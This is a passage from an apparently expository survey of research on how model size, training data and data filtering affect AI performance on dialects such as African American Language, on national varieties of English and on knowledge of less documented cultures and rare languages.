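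The token result fits what Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies, where longer training on an unchanged mixture did little to help models learn material below the threshold frequency. The corpora are much larger than the token counts in this test, so the extra tokens presumably included new documents, but in the same proportions as before. However, the model had only 40 million parameters and may have had no capacity left for the details of any variety. The test doesn't show how extra tokens would affect a larger model, or how extra tokens from Nigeria would affect a model of either size.

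The parameter result is harder to explain, because a larger model should have a lower threshold and so more room for rare material. As models grow, they may first learn details that are common in American text, while the Nigerian equivalents remain too rare to learn. The relative gap would then widen for a while and narrow once models were large enough to learn the Nigerian details too. Held and colleagues did not test this. Their compute budgets of up to 10^20 FLOPs are at least a hundred thousand times smaller than those of leading models, and probably too small to show the gap starting to narrow.

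These tests also don't fully explain why Gopher's gap looked constant. The Gopher comparison increased only model size, but increasing model size is what changed the gaps in Held and colleagues' tests. The remaining differences include the dialect, the use of tweets instead of longer written texts, and the precision of the measurement, since a change of less than 1 percent per tenfold increase is easy to miss on a plot.

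ICE is also limited as a source on disadvantaged speakers because all its contributors had at least a high-school education. Their written English is probably closer to the international standard than most everyday speech in Lagos or Colombo, so the measured gaps may be too small. Held and colleagues also caution that nobody has thoroughly studied how a model's prediction error on a dialect relates to its usefulness to that dialect's speakers.

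### Reasoning problems in AAL

Tests that ask a model to solve the same problem in two dialects come closer to measuring usefulness. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built one such benchmark, ReDial, by hiring 13 speakers of AAL to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems from seven existing benchmarks. The rewriters checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAL checked that the rewrites kept every number and condition. Those who rewrote the programming problems had a background in computer science.

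Averaged across models, accuracy was 59.7 percent on the standard versions and 52.9 percent on the AAL versions. GPT-4o dropped from 83.2 to 71.6 percent, largely because its accuracy on planning problems fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its overall loss to 4.3 points. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and that model lost 2.6 points.

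Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. When answering directly, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.9 points lower on AAL than on standard English, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 6.6 points lower. The smaller model got about half of the problems wrong in either dialect, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The larger model was still more accurate on AAL than the smaller one was on standard English.

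Yang repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which later models have since replaced. All eight models still did worse on AAL overall. The last column below divides each model's error rate on AAL by its error rate on standard English, using the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Standard English, % correct | AAL, % correct | Difference, points | Ratio of error rates |
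|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-3, larger model | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 1.08 |

The gap in points is smaller for the larger model in three of the four families, but the ratio of errors between dialects is smaller only for Gemma. The two measures differ most clearly for Qwen, whose larger model makes far fewer mistakes than the 8-billion-parameter one in both dialects but still makes 57 percent more mistakes on AAL than on standard English. With about 1,200 problems, differences of a point or two between models could easily be chance, so the table is better evidence that the gap persists than that it changes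 with size.

It is also a poor guide to progress since 2024. Yang rebuilt the problem set, corrected many spelling and punctuation errors, and made the planning problems harder by requiring answers in seconds. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 were therefore given slightly different tests, so their gaps of 11.6 and 3.1 points are not directly comparable.

Unfamiliar spelling alone does not seem to explain the loss. In another comparison, AAL lowered models' scores by 3.09 points, while random typing errors, odd capitalization and translation into other languages lowered them by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. One of those conditions deleted 15 percent of the letters. Models evidently perform better on damaged standard English than on intact AAL, although human rewriting may have made a few problems slightly harder or more ambiguous, despite the checks.

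### Tokenizers, gradients and reward models

Yang looked for the source of the gap at several stages, beginning with the tokenizer. AAL text takes slightly more tokens per word than standard English, and models might reason less well about words split into pieces. To test this, Yang forced nine models to read the problems one character at a time, which removes any difference in how the tokenizer splits the two dialects. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way the tokenizer splits the questions is therefore not the main cause of the gap. However, the models were trained on text split by the usual tokenizer, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect during training.

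A comparison between dialects also suggests that token counts don't drive accuracy. Yang measured token counts on text from *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a program that rewrites standard English by applying a dialect's documented grammatical rules. AAL, Appalachian and Chicano English took more tokens than the standard versions, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer, and the order was the same for all seven tokenizers. If token counts drove accuracy, models should do comparatively well on Singaporean English. But *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which also used *Multi-VALUE*, found some of its largest accuracy losses on that dialect.

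Yang then compared gradients, the parameter changes that would most quickly reduce a model's error on a given document. If a model treated two versions of a problem as equivalent, their gradients should point in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the AAL and standard versions of a problem scored 0.35 on average across nine base models. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57, and a standard problem and a copy missing 15 percent of its letters scored 0.36.

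Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. The measurement supports a weaker claim, because it compares gradient directions, which reveal little about difficulty. Training on AAL text should move a model towards AAL's own forms, which standard text cannot do, so a low score may partly mean that the model is learning something new. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmarks and may share stock phrases, which would make their gradients more alike.

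The prediction errors from the same experiment are easier to interpret. All nine models had higher loss on AAL, by an average of 0.56 per token, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 and did not depend on whether a model had 1 billion or 12 billion parameters, or on whether it could solve the problem. Much as with Gopher, larger models did not close the gap.

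The last possible cause of the gap that Yang tested was the reward model, which scores answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers, changing only the dialect of the problems. Average scores changed significantly in eight of the models, but all the effects were small and they had no consistent direction. Answers to programming problems tended to score higher when the problems were in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems tended to score higher when the problems were in AAL. When Yang presented single words and word fragments as answers, those that occurred only in dialect text scored higher than those that occurred only in standard text.

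Such erratic preferences are unlikely to cause a steady disadvantage on reasoning problems, but they would not correct one either. Because the full answers were identical in both conditions, the experiment cannot show whether reward models discourage an assistant from replying in AAL. Yang trained no models, so the paper can show that dialects differ at each stage it examined, but not which stage causes the loss of accuracy.

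### A few troublesome constructions

Pan and colleagues tested how dialect grammar affects Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. They used *Multi-VALUE* to convert the questions in three multiple-choice tests into six dialects and left the answers in standard English. They report accuracy losses of up to about 20 percent.

That figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, and it exaggerates the harm for weak models. Gemma-2B got 34.1 percent of the MMLU questions right in both standard and Singaporean English, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In Singaporean English it missed 21.6 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. A model that is partly guessing changes its answers when the wording changes. GPT-4o mini gives a better idea of the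 effect. Its accuracy on the same test fell from 71.5 percent in standard English to 68.7 percent in Singaporean English and 69.2 percent in AAL.

Pan and colleagues then applied the grammatical rules one at a time. Some, such as dropping "the," seldom lowered accuracy, so the models were not reacting to every change of wording. Three rules did particular damage:

- "it" in place of "there," as in "it's a problem with the engine"
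- leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, as in "she a doctor"
- "y'all" in place of "you"

The researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and to which one of these rules applied. On those questions, that rule alone accounted for at least 45 percent of the accuracy lost when they converted the questions fully into the dialect. In AAL, Appalachian English and Southern English, it accounted for 64 to 85 percent. These percentages exclude questions that the rule doesn't change, so they are not shares of the whole dialect gap.

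Of the 20 rules that significantly lowered accuracy, nine occur in more than one of the dialects. If models learn dialects rule by rule, training on examples of a few constructions might therefore help several groups of speakers at once. Pan and colleagues suggest this remedy but did not test it. Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, because "y'all" is common on the web. It is rare in exam questions, though, and models may have trouble with a common word in a setting where it seldom appears.

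Dialect text generated by rules can understate or exaggerate how a dialect differs from the standard. Lin and colleagues found that using rules to add AAL features to standard problems lowered accuracy less than having people rewrite them, because the rules miss the conversational habits of real speakers. The linguists and native speakers who worked with Oh and colleagues found many rule-generated sentences exaggerated or old-fashioned. For example, one rule inserted "thou" into Irish English.

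*Multi-VALUE* includes a small comparison of two translation models, with 615 million and 1.3 billion parameters, both compressed from the same larger model. Switching the English input to a dialect lowered the quality of German translations by an average of 19.5 percent in the smaller model and 18.0 percent in the larger. The larger model also had a smaller gap for Gujarati and Russian, but not for Chinese. The paper suggests that compression may harm performance on dialects more than on standard English. This matters to users because companies often serve compressed models to save money.

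### Recognizing and producing a dialect

Model size most clearly helps with a different skill, identifying a national variety of English and choosing a reply that suits it. Oh and colleagues worked with native linguists to create matching conversations in nine varieties that differ in vocabulary, spelling and grammar. They tested 17 models, all released in 2025, on both tasks. Accuracy rose with model size, then leveled off at around 70 percent among the largest models. The leveling-off is less certain than the rise because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, so the researchers used rough estimates.

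Small models mostly guessed a dominant variety. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored lower than it would have by always answering "British." Longer conversations contain more clues, but the small models did worse on them. A short conversation often fits several varieties, so a guess of "American" or "British" has a good chance of counting as correct, while a longer one usually has only one right answer.

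Even the large models usually failed to identify Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it 33 percent of the time and called it American 31 percent of the time, while Qwen3-235B identified it 15 percent of the time and called it American 69 percent. Yet Held and colleagues found that Canadian English was catching up with US English in prediction error. Both results can hold because a model can predict Canadian text well by treating nearly all of it as American, so error can fall even when the model loses what makes a variety distinct.

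The same bias towards dominant varieties appeared when Oh and colleagues used leading models to write their conversations. The models tended to use standard American grammar even when prompted for something else. They also used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling, and changed an Australian's "eggplant" to the British "aubergine."

Speakers do not necessarily want a model to imitate them more fully. The linguists judged that models should avoid up to 90 percent of a dialect's documented grammatical features in their replies, depending on the dialect. When native speakers of six varieties compared two versions of a reply, they preferred the more restrained one, which still used local vocabulary and spelling, in about 81 percent of cases. They therefore preferred a lightly localized standard English to either American English or a full imitation of everyday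 speech.

Fine-tuning can also improve recognition without a larger model. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their conversations, its accuracy on single exchanges rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent, above that of the largest models. Some of this gain comes from practice with the same kind of machine-generated text and the same question format. On real ICE texts from six countries, accuracy rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent. A model of 8 billion parameters can therefore learn to distinguish these varieties better than it does after ordinary training.

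## How knowledge of less documented cultures changes with scale

When Held and colleagues trained a small text model on more tokens, its predictions improved about equally for every variety of English. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of one kind of scale, the number of unique documents, but they used captioned images.

The researchers gathered 100 billion images from the web and paired each with its page title and alt-text, the short description a page supplies for people who cannot see the image. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. They then made two smaller datasets by randomly sampling 1 percent and 10 percent of the collection. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, which meant one pass through the full collection, ten through the 10-billion sample or a hundred through the 1-billion sample. Models of the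 same size therefore used the same amount of computation, and only the number of different examples varied.

The models do not write text. They learn which caption belongs to which image, and the tests ask them to choose among labels, captions or countries. The largest had about 600 million parameters. The table gives average error rates in percent:

| Model | Western tests, 10 billion pairs | Western tests, 100 billion pairs | Cultural tests, 10 billion pairs | Cultural tests, 100 billion pairs |
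|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35.1 | 35.1 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Middle | 27.6 | 26.9 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Largest | 24.5 | 24.5 | 41.8 | 39.5 |

The Western tests include ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The extra data made no significant difference on these tests (p = 0.9, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if dataset size had no effect). The difference was significant on the cultural tests (p = 0.002), where errors fell in 16 of 18 comparisons (six tests at three model sizes).

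Most of the gain came from geolocation, in which a model sees a few labeled photos from each place and then must identify where new photos were taken. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from around the world, the middle-sized model's geolocation accuracy rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent, but the same model became slightly worse at recognizing the items themselves.

### New examples and repeated ones

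The results for Telugu show most clearly why unique examples matter. In this test the model sees an image and has to find its Telugu caption. Telugu made up about 0.036 percent of all three datasets, so every model saw roughly 36 million Telugu examples over a full run. In the smallest dataset these were the same 360,000 pairs a hundred times over. In the largest they were all different. The largest model's accuracy, in percent, developed as follows:

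| Examples seen in training | 1-billion dataset | 10-billion dataset | 100-billion dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 billion | 4.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 33 billion | 3.4 | 23.0 | 27.4 |
| 100 billion | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

For the first 10 billion training examples, neither of the two larger datasets repeats, and the models trained on them perform about equally well. Their performance diverges once the 10-billion dataset starts to repeat. On the 1-billion dataset, training thirty times longer did not improve the model's Telugu.

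Repeating a pair helps a model remember that pair, but the test uses captions the model has never seen. To match those, it needs enough different sentences to learn what the words mean. English made up 35 percent of the data, so even the smallest dataset had some 350 million English pairs. Repeating them did little harm to the English results, but a model runs out of new examples much sooner in a rare language.

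A small sample may also miss some concepts entirely. If ten images in the full collection show a particular festival, a random 1 percent sample has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99^10), and a 10 percent sample has a 35 percent chance (0.9^10). If the sample contains none, repeating it during training cannot teach the model about the festival.

Larger models made better use of new examples. With 100 billion different image-caption pairs, Telugu accuracy was 19.5 percent in the smallest model and 34.7 percent in the largest. With 1 billion pairs, it was below 4 percent at every size, so a larger model helped only when the data was varied enough. Maori made up only 0.001 percent of the data, so even the full collection, with about a million Maori pairs, was too small. The largest model matched only about 1 percent of images with the right Maori caption.

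The Dollar Street result is weaker evidence for the value of unique examples than it looks. After 3 billion training examples, the largest model already did 5.8 points better with the 100-billion dataset than with the 10-billion one. The number of unique examples cannot explain this lead, because neither dataset had repeated anything by then and the smaller one is a random sample of the larger. The lead was 5.4 points at the end of training, although in the middle-sized model it grew from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the improvement.

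It is also unclear how much of the benefit carries over to models that generate text. Wang and colleagues built the middle-sized image models into PaliGemma, which captions images and answers questions about them. They found no consistent gains from the larger dataset, even in multilingual tests, although few of these tests target cultural knowledge.

### Differences between regions and between incomes

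Wang and colleagues also report that the largest dataset reduced disparity, which they define as the difference in accuracy between the groups on which a model does best and worst. Their figures, in percentage points, support this for regions but not clearly for income:

| Model | Gap between regions, 10 → 100 billion pairs | Gap between income groups, 10 → 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5.5 → 4.4 | 29.9 → 29.0 |
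| Middle | 4.0 → 2.8 | 29.8 → 30.4 |
| Largest | 3.0 → 2.7 | 33.0 → 32.1 |

The regional figures come from GeoDE, a set of photos of everyday objects from six parts of the world. In the middle-sized model, accuracy on African photos rose from 91.8 to 93.5 percent, while accuracy on European photos rose by 0.4 points. In the smallest model, however, the gap between African and European photos narrowed mainly because accuracy on European photos fell.

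The income figures come from Dollar Street. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on items from the poorest homes and fell by 0.8 on items from the richest, so the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy fell for the richest homes. In the middle-sized model, accuracy on items from the poorest homes fell by 2 points. Even with 100 billion pairs, each model recognized about a third of the items from the poorest homes and more than 60 percent of those from the richest. This is likely because people in the poorest homes put few photos of their stoves and toothbrushes online, so such photos stay rare in a crawl of any size.

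### Filtering, and giving rare languages more weight

Developers seldom train on unfiltered data, so Wang and colleagues tested how filtering affects these gains. They trained middle-sized models on three datasets of 5 billion pairs. The first was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained English pairs that CLIP, an older image-text model, scored as well matched. The third contained pairs that their own classifier, trained for this purpose, picked out as well matched.

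After 30 billion training examples, the average error on Western tests was 23.2 percent with the random sample, 22.1 percent with the CLIP filter and 23.4 percent with the classifier. On cultural tests it was 49.5, 55.0 and 61.8 percent, respectively. Compared with the random sample, the CLIP filter lowered the average error by about one point on Western tests but raised it by more than five points on cultural tests. The classifier did not lower the average error on either.

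With the classifier, the error on landmarks rose from 44 to 70 percent, while the error on Dollar Street's household items fell by about two points. A plausible explanation is that such filters favor captions that describe what is visible. "A clay pot on a stove" matches a photo better than "my aunt's kitchen in Ibadan," but only the second caption could teach a model what kitchens in Ibadan look like.

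Keeping only English pairs probably did harm too. On Dollar Street geolocation, the model trained on random English pairs reached 27 percent accuracy. A model of the same size, trained similarly on unfiltered pairs in all languages, reached 36 percent, even though it had only 1 billion distinct pairs.

In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1 percent of the training examples, from between 0.001 and 0.267 percent. For the middle-sized model on the 10-billion dataset, the average error in these languages fell from 77.1 to 72.0 percent. A model trained on the 100-billion dataset with the original shares had a higher error, 75.0 percent. Errors in the other languages rose by less than a percentage point.

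Reweighting also suggests that repetition can sometimes help. On the 1-billion dataset, it raised the middle-sized model's Telugu accuracy from 3.9 to 19.0 percent. The number of different Telugu pairs presumably stayed at about 360,000, so the model must have trained on each one thousands of times. Increasing Telugu's share helped where longer training at the original share had not, as with the invented biographies that stayed below a threshold frequency. Variety still mattered, because the reweighted 10-billion dataset brought accuracy to 32.2 percent. Increasing the dataset to 100 billion pairs added only 1.5 points, compared with 7 points before reweighting.

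Reweighting the data toward rare languages did not reliably improve cultural knowledge. It lowered the average cultural error slightly with 100 billion pairs, from 44.0 to 43.3 percent, but raised it slightly with the smaller datasets.

### Why the dialect test came out differently

Held and colleagues lengthened the training run in their dialect test, so the model trained on more of everything. In their image experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the length fixed and replaced repeated examples with new ones. A text model that still has new documents to train on would not show the benefit Wang and colleagues measured, because its rare material is not repeating yet.

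The measures also differ in how much they reflect local knowledge. Common words dominate next-token loss, so a model could learn what Sri Lankan kitchens contain while its loss on Sri Lankan English hardly changes. The same knowledge would directly improve its score on a geolocation test. Images may also make local knowledge easier to learn, since a photo can show roofs, plants and road signs that its caption doesn't mention.

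Model size could matter too. The text model had only 40 million parameters, and the smallest image model gained the least from the new data. Language could also matter, because Telugu is a separate language, while a model can predict most of a Nigerian news article using patterns learned from American ones.

None of this shows that unique text documents would help a language model learn about less documented cultures as much as unique images helped here. To find out, someone would have to train text models of the same size for the same length of time on corpora with different numbers of unique documents, then test their local knowledge.

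### Exam questions from 86 countries

For text models, the best evidence concerns parameter count. *INCLUDE-2.0* contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. Native speakers checked the questions, and about 78 percent were previously unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

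Besides questions about region-anchored and region-embedded knowledge, the benchmark includes region-agnostic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics. It also includes region-conditional questions, such as the speed limit or the voting age, whose answers depend on the country. Separating the four categories helps show whether a model lacks a fact, struggles with the language or applies another country's rules.

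All 24 model setups tested did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The drop averaged 14.5 points for four commercial models, which newer releases have since overtaken, and 14.4 points for open-weight models.

The similar averages hide large differences between models. The table gives accuracy on questions in their original language, with the relative gap in error rates in the last column:

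| Model | Region-anchored, % correct | Region-embedded, % correct | Difference, points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 1.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.9 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 | 20.1 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61.6 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 1.59 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.7 | 43.1 | 19.6 | 1.53 |
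| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 23.0 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 | 1.82 |

In the Gemma 3 and Llama families, the gap widens with model size, both in points and in relative terms. In Qwen 3 it narrows a little. Gemini 3.5 Flash has one of the smallest gaps in points but one of the largest relative gaps, because it makes so few mistakes on well-documented facts.

### Guessing and ceilings

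Llama 3.1 8B got 29.5 percent of the region-embedded questions right, close to the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Its gap was small because it had little knowledge of either kind and could hardly have scored lower on these questions.

A rough correction assumes that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

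By this estimate, Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge covered 18 percent of the region-anchored answers and 6 percent of the region-embedded ones, while the 70B model's covered 54 and 27 percent. The gap widened from 12 to 27 percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms, because local knowledge grew more than fourfold while widely documented knowledge tripled.

The correction is crude because models can rule out silly options even when they can't identify the right answer, and they can also favor a wrong answer that is famous. The benchmark also counts an answer in an unreadable format as wrong, which may lower small models' scores more.

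At the top of the scale, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 6.4 points higher than Gemma 4 31B on region-anchored questions and 18.2 points higher on region-embedded ones. A model that already scores 80 percent on region-anchored questions has little left to gain on them, so the gap between the two question types almost has to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

The scores suggest that a gap first opens as models learn the well-documented facts and later closes as they learn the local ones, as we would expect if models learn only facts above a threshold frequency. However, Google has not published the size of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the model's lead may also come from better multilingual data or more careful post-training. The comparison therefore cannot show that adding parameters alone would close the gap.

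The labels are also somewhat circular. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into the four categories partly by estimating whether major English-language sources cover each fact. Lower scores on region-embedded questions are therefore expected, because that category consists of facts that seem hard to find in English. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched human annotators' labels about 80 percent of the time. The two kinds of question also come from different exams and subjects, so one kind may simply be harder.

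In other tests, larger models also know more about particular cultures, but the results don't show that the gaps disappear. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how appropriate models' answers were in Arabic cultural settings. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 1.98 at 0.8 billion parameters to 3.77 at 27 billion. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 3.86, the same as Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic. As the paper notes, larger models probably score higher partly because they follow delicate instructions better.

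*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on French quiz questions and found that larger ones were generally more accurate but still did worse on music, films and celebrities than on history or geography. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, scored 17 points lower on music than on history. Even in French, a heavily documented language, models know less about everyday culture than about the subjects encyclopedias cover.

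A model also cannot deduce a custom it has never read about. *CultureScope* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not necessarily help when a model lacked the relevant cultural knowledge. Adding a few cultural facts to the prompt could make answers worse, and accuracy improved only when the prompt contained enough of them.

### Asking in English or in the local language

A model might know a local fact but fail to understand the question, so *INCLUDE-2.0* pairs every question with an English translation. To test whether the gap between the two versions closes as models get larger, the researchers fitted a statistical model to open-weight models' results on region-agnostic questions, which should not require local knowledge.

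Larger models did better overall. At the average model size, the odds of a correct answer were about 31 percent lower in the original language than in English. This gap was estimated to narrow slightly as models grow, but the credible interval for the effect ran from −0.21 to 0.45, where negative values mean the gap widens. The evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that size closes the gap. In raw accuracy, the gap shrank with size in several families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.0 at 27 billion, and in Llama 3.1 it fell from 16.3 to 10.1 points. In Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, it was 9.2 points at both 8 and 70 billion.

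On questions about particular regions, the four commercial models, which were the strongest, all did better in the original language than in English, by 4 to 10 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight setups did better in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 75.2 percent of region-embedded questions correctly in the original language but only 63.3 percent in English translation. A model that learned about a dish from Amharic text may recall it more easily when asked in Amharic, although poor translation could also produce the difference.

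*INCLUDE-2.0* calls a question "knowledge-dark" if the tested models as a group did no better than chance on it in either language. This was true of 13.6 percent of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions overall, but of 34 percent of those from Ghana and 30 percent of those from Nigeria. For both countries, about half of the knowledge-dark questions had scores significantly below chance, which means that the models tended to give the same wrong answer. They may have been choosing a better-known alternative, though errors in the answer keys could have the same effect.

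### Tracing a dish back to its documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents a model's associations with a culture come from, which exam scores do not show. They used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Nigerian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing, then used another language model to extract the foods and garments.

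For each item, they looked for documents that could have taught the model to connect it with the culture. A document that mentions Nigeria once in a list of fifty countries says little about Nigerian food, so they first compared mentions:

signal = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures)

A signal of zero or more means that the document mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. Such a document counted as evidence if the culture and the food appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the length of text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If the signal was between −1 and 0, the document counted only if they appeared within two sentences of each other.

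Li and colleagues then calculated a score for each culture by dividing the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the food. If a soup appears in 10,000 documents, of which 3,000 count as evidence for Nigeria and 100 for Ghana, its scores are 0.30 for Nigeria and 0.01 for Ghana. They classified an association as memorized if the culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the cultures for which the model had produced the item. For items produced for five cultures or fewer, they used a simpler rule based on the highest score.

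The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, with an average of about 11. It had memorized at least one clothing item for only 45 cultures, with an average of about 2. It tended to memorize more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

Even when the model had memorized something specific, it usually wrote something generic. Foods it produced for more than half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice and meat, made up only 4 percent of the different foods but appeared in 79 percent of its food responses. Memorized foods appeared in about 4 percent of responses on average, ranging from none for Trinidad to 42 percent for Mexico. Generic clothing, such as jeans and shirts, appeared in 91 percent of clothing responses. Nearly all the generic garments were at least a thousand times as frequent in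 the corpus as the memorized ones.

The model also attributed items from one culture to another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbor. The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.76). Answers about cultures with few documents on food tended to include more dishes from other cultures.

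The method has trouble with food that several countries share. It classified biryani as memorized for India and treated its appearance for Pakistan as borrowing, although people in Pakistan eat biryani too. Because the method looks for one culture that stands out, it tends to assign a shared dish to whichever country has more text. People from eight of the cultures judged which items were typical of their own culture, and their answers agreed with the classification better for clothing than for food.

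Li and colleagues also did not retrain the model without the documents they identified, so they showed only a correlation between the documents and the answers. Kandpal and colleagues did retrain a model this way for trivia. A later version of OLMo-7B gave similar results to the first, but both versions have 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether a larger model would name fewer generic dishes.

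Nigeria was among the five cultures with the most memorized foods, even though it had a high share of knowledge-dark exam questions. The two results concern different parts of Nigerian culture. Plenty of English text covers the country's best-known dishes, while *INCLUDE-2.0* draws on exams in 13 Nigerian languages. On questions in Tangale, one of these languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 25.3 percent, about the same as guessing.

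## Which writers and dialects the text filters remove

A page that a crawler finds must still pass several filters before a model can learn from it. Developers have good reasons to filter. Crawls contain plenty of stray code and boilerplate such as privacy policies, and *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl, even after filtering. But the filters remove text from some dialects, trades and regions much more often than from others.

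Suppose a short blog post about family meals contains this sentence in African American Language (AAL): "My auntie be cooking on Sundays, and ain't nobody leaving hungry." In standard English it would be "My aunt cooks on Sundays, and nobody leaves hungry." Most filters keep or remove whole pages, so whether the sentence stays in the data also depends on the rest of the post.

### Word blocklists

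A blocklist filter drops any page that contains a banned word. C4's developers used a list originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "porn," "sex" and slurs, some of which the people they target have reclaimed. The Sunday post passes because it contains none of these words, but the filter would drop it if its writer also mentioned a nephew's sex education class.

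In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Longer pages have more chances to contain a banned word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into clusters by topic, and only 31 percent were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

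Filtering was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

To estimate which dialects the blocklist affected, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity where the tweets were posted. They labeled each page as African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned or "other" English, depending on which category the classifier rated most probable. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42 percent of African American English pages and 32 percent of Hispanic-aligned pages, compared with 6.2 percent of white-aligned pages and 7.2 percent of pages in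 the "other" category.

Some developers block web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes this approach for OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. OSCAR's developers started from a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses that schools use to control internet access. Such a list ignores the wording of a page, so a slur or a medical term cannot get the page removed. However, the list covers some social networks where users may post adult material, so it can remove harmless posts too.

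### Language identification

A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and developers keep the pages that score above a cutoff. For English, the cutoff was 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA models and 0.99 for C4, though the two used different identifiers. Almost every word of the Sunday post is also common in standard English, so it would probably pass a low cutoff, but a post with many dialect spellings might fail a high one. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web pages that Blodgett's classifier had labeled as AAL or white-aligned English. The language identifier gave the AAL pages lower scores.

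In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves, so they didn't have to guess who wrote a page from its language. They collected 10.3 million websites with such pages from Common Crawl and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages. They ran ten filters on one other page from each site. For most of the filters that give a score, they checked whose pages scored in the bottom 10 percent and whose scored in the top 10 percent.

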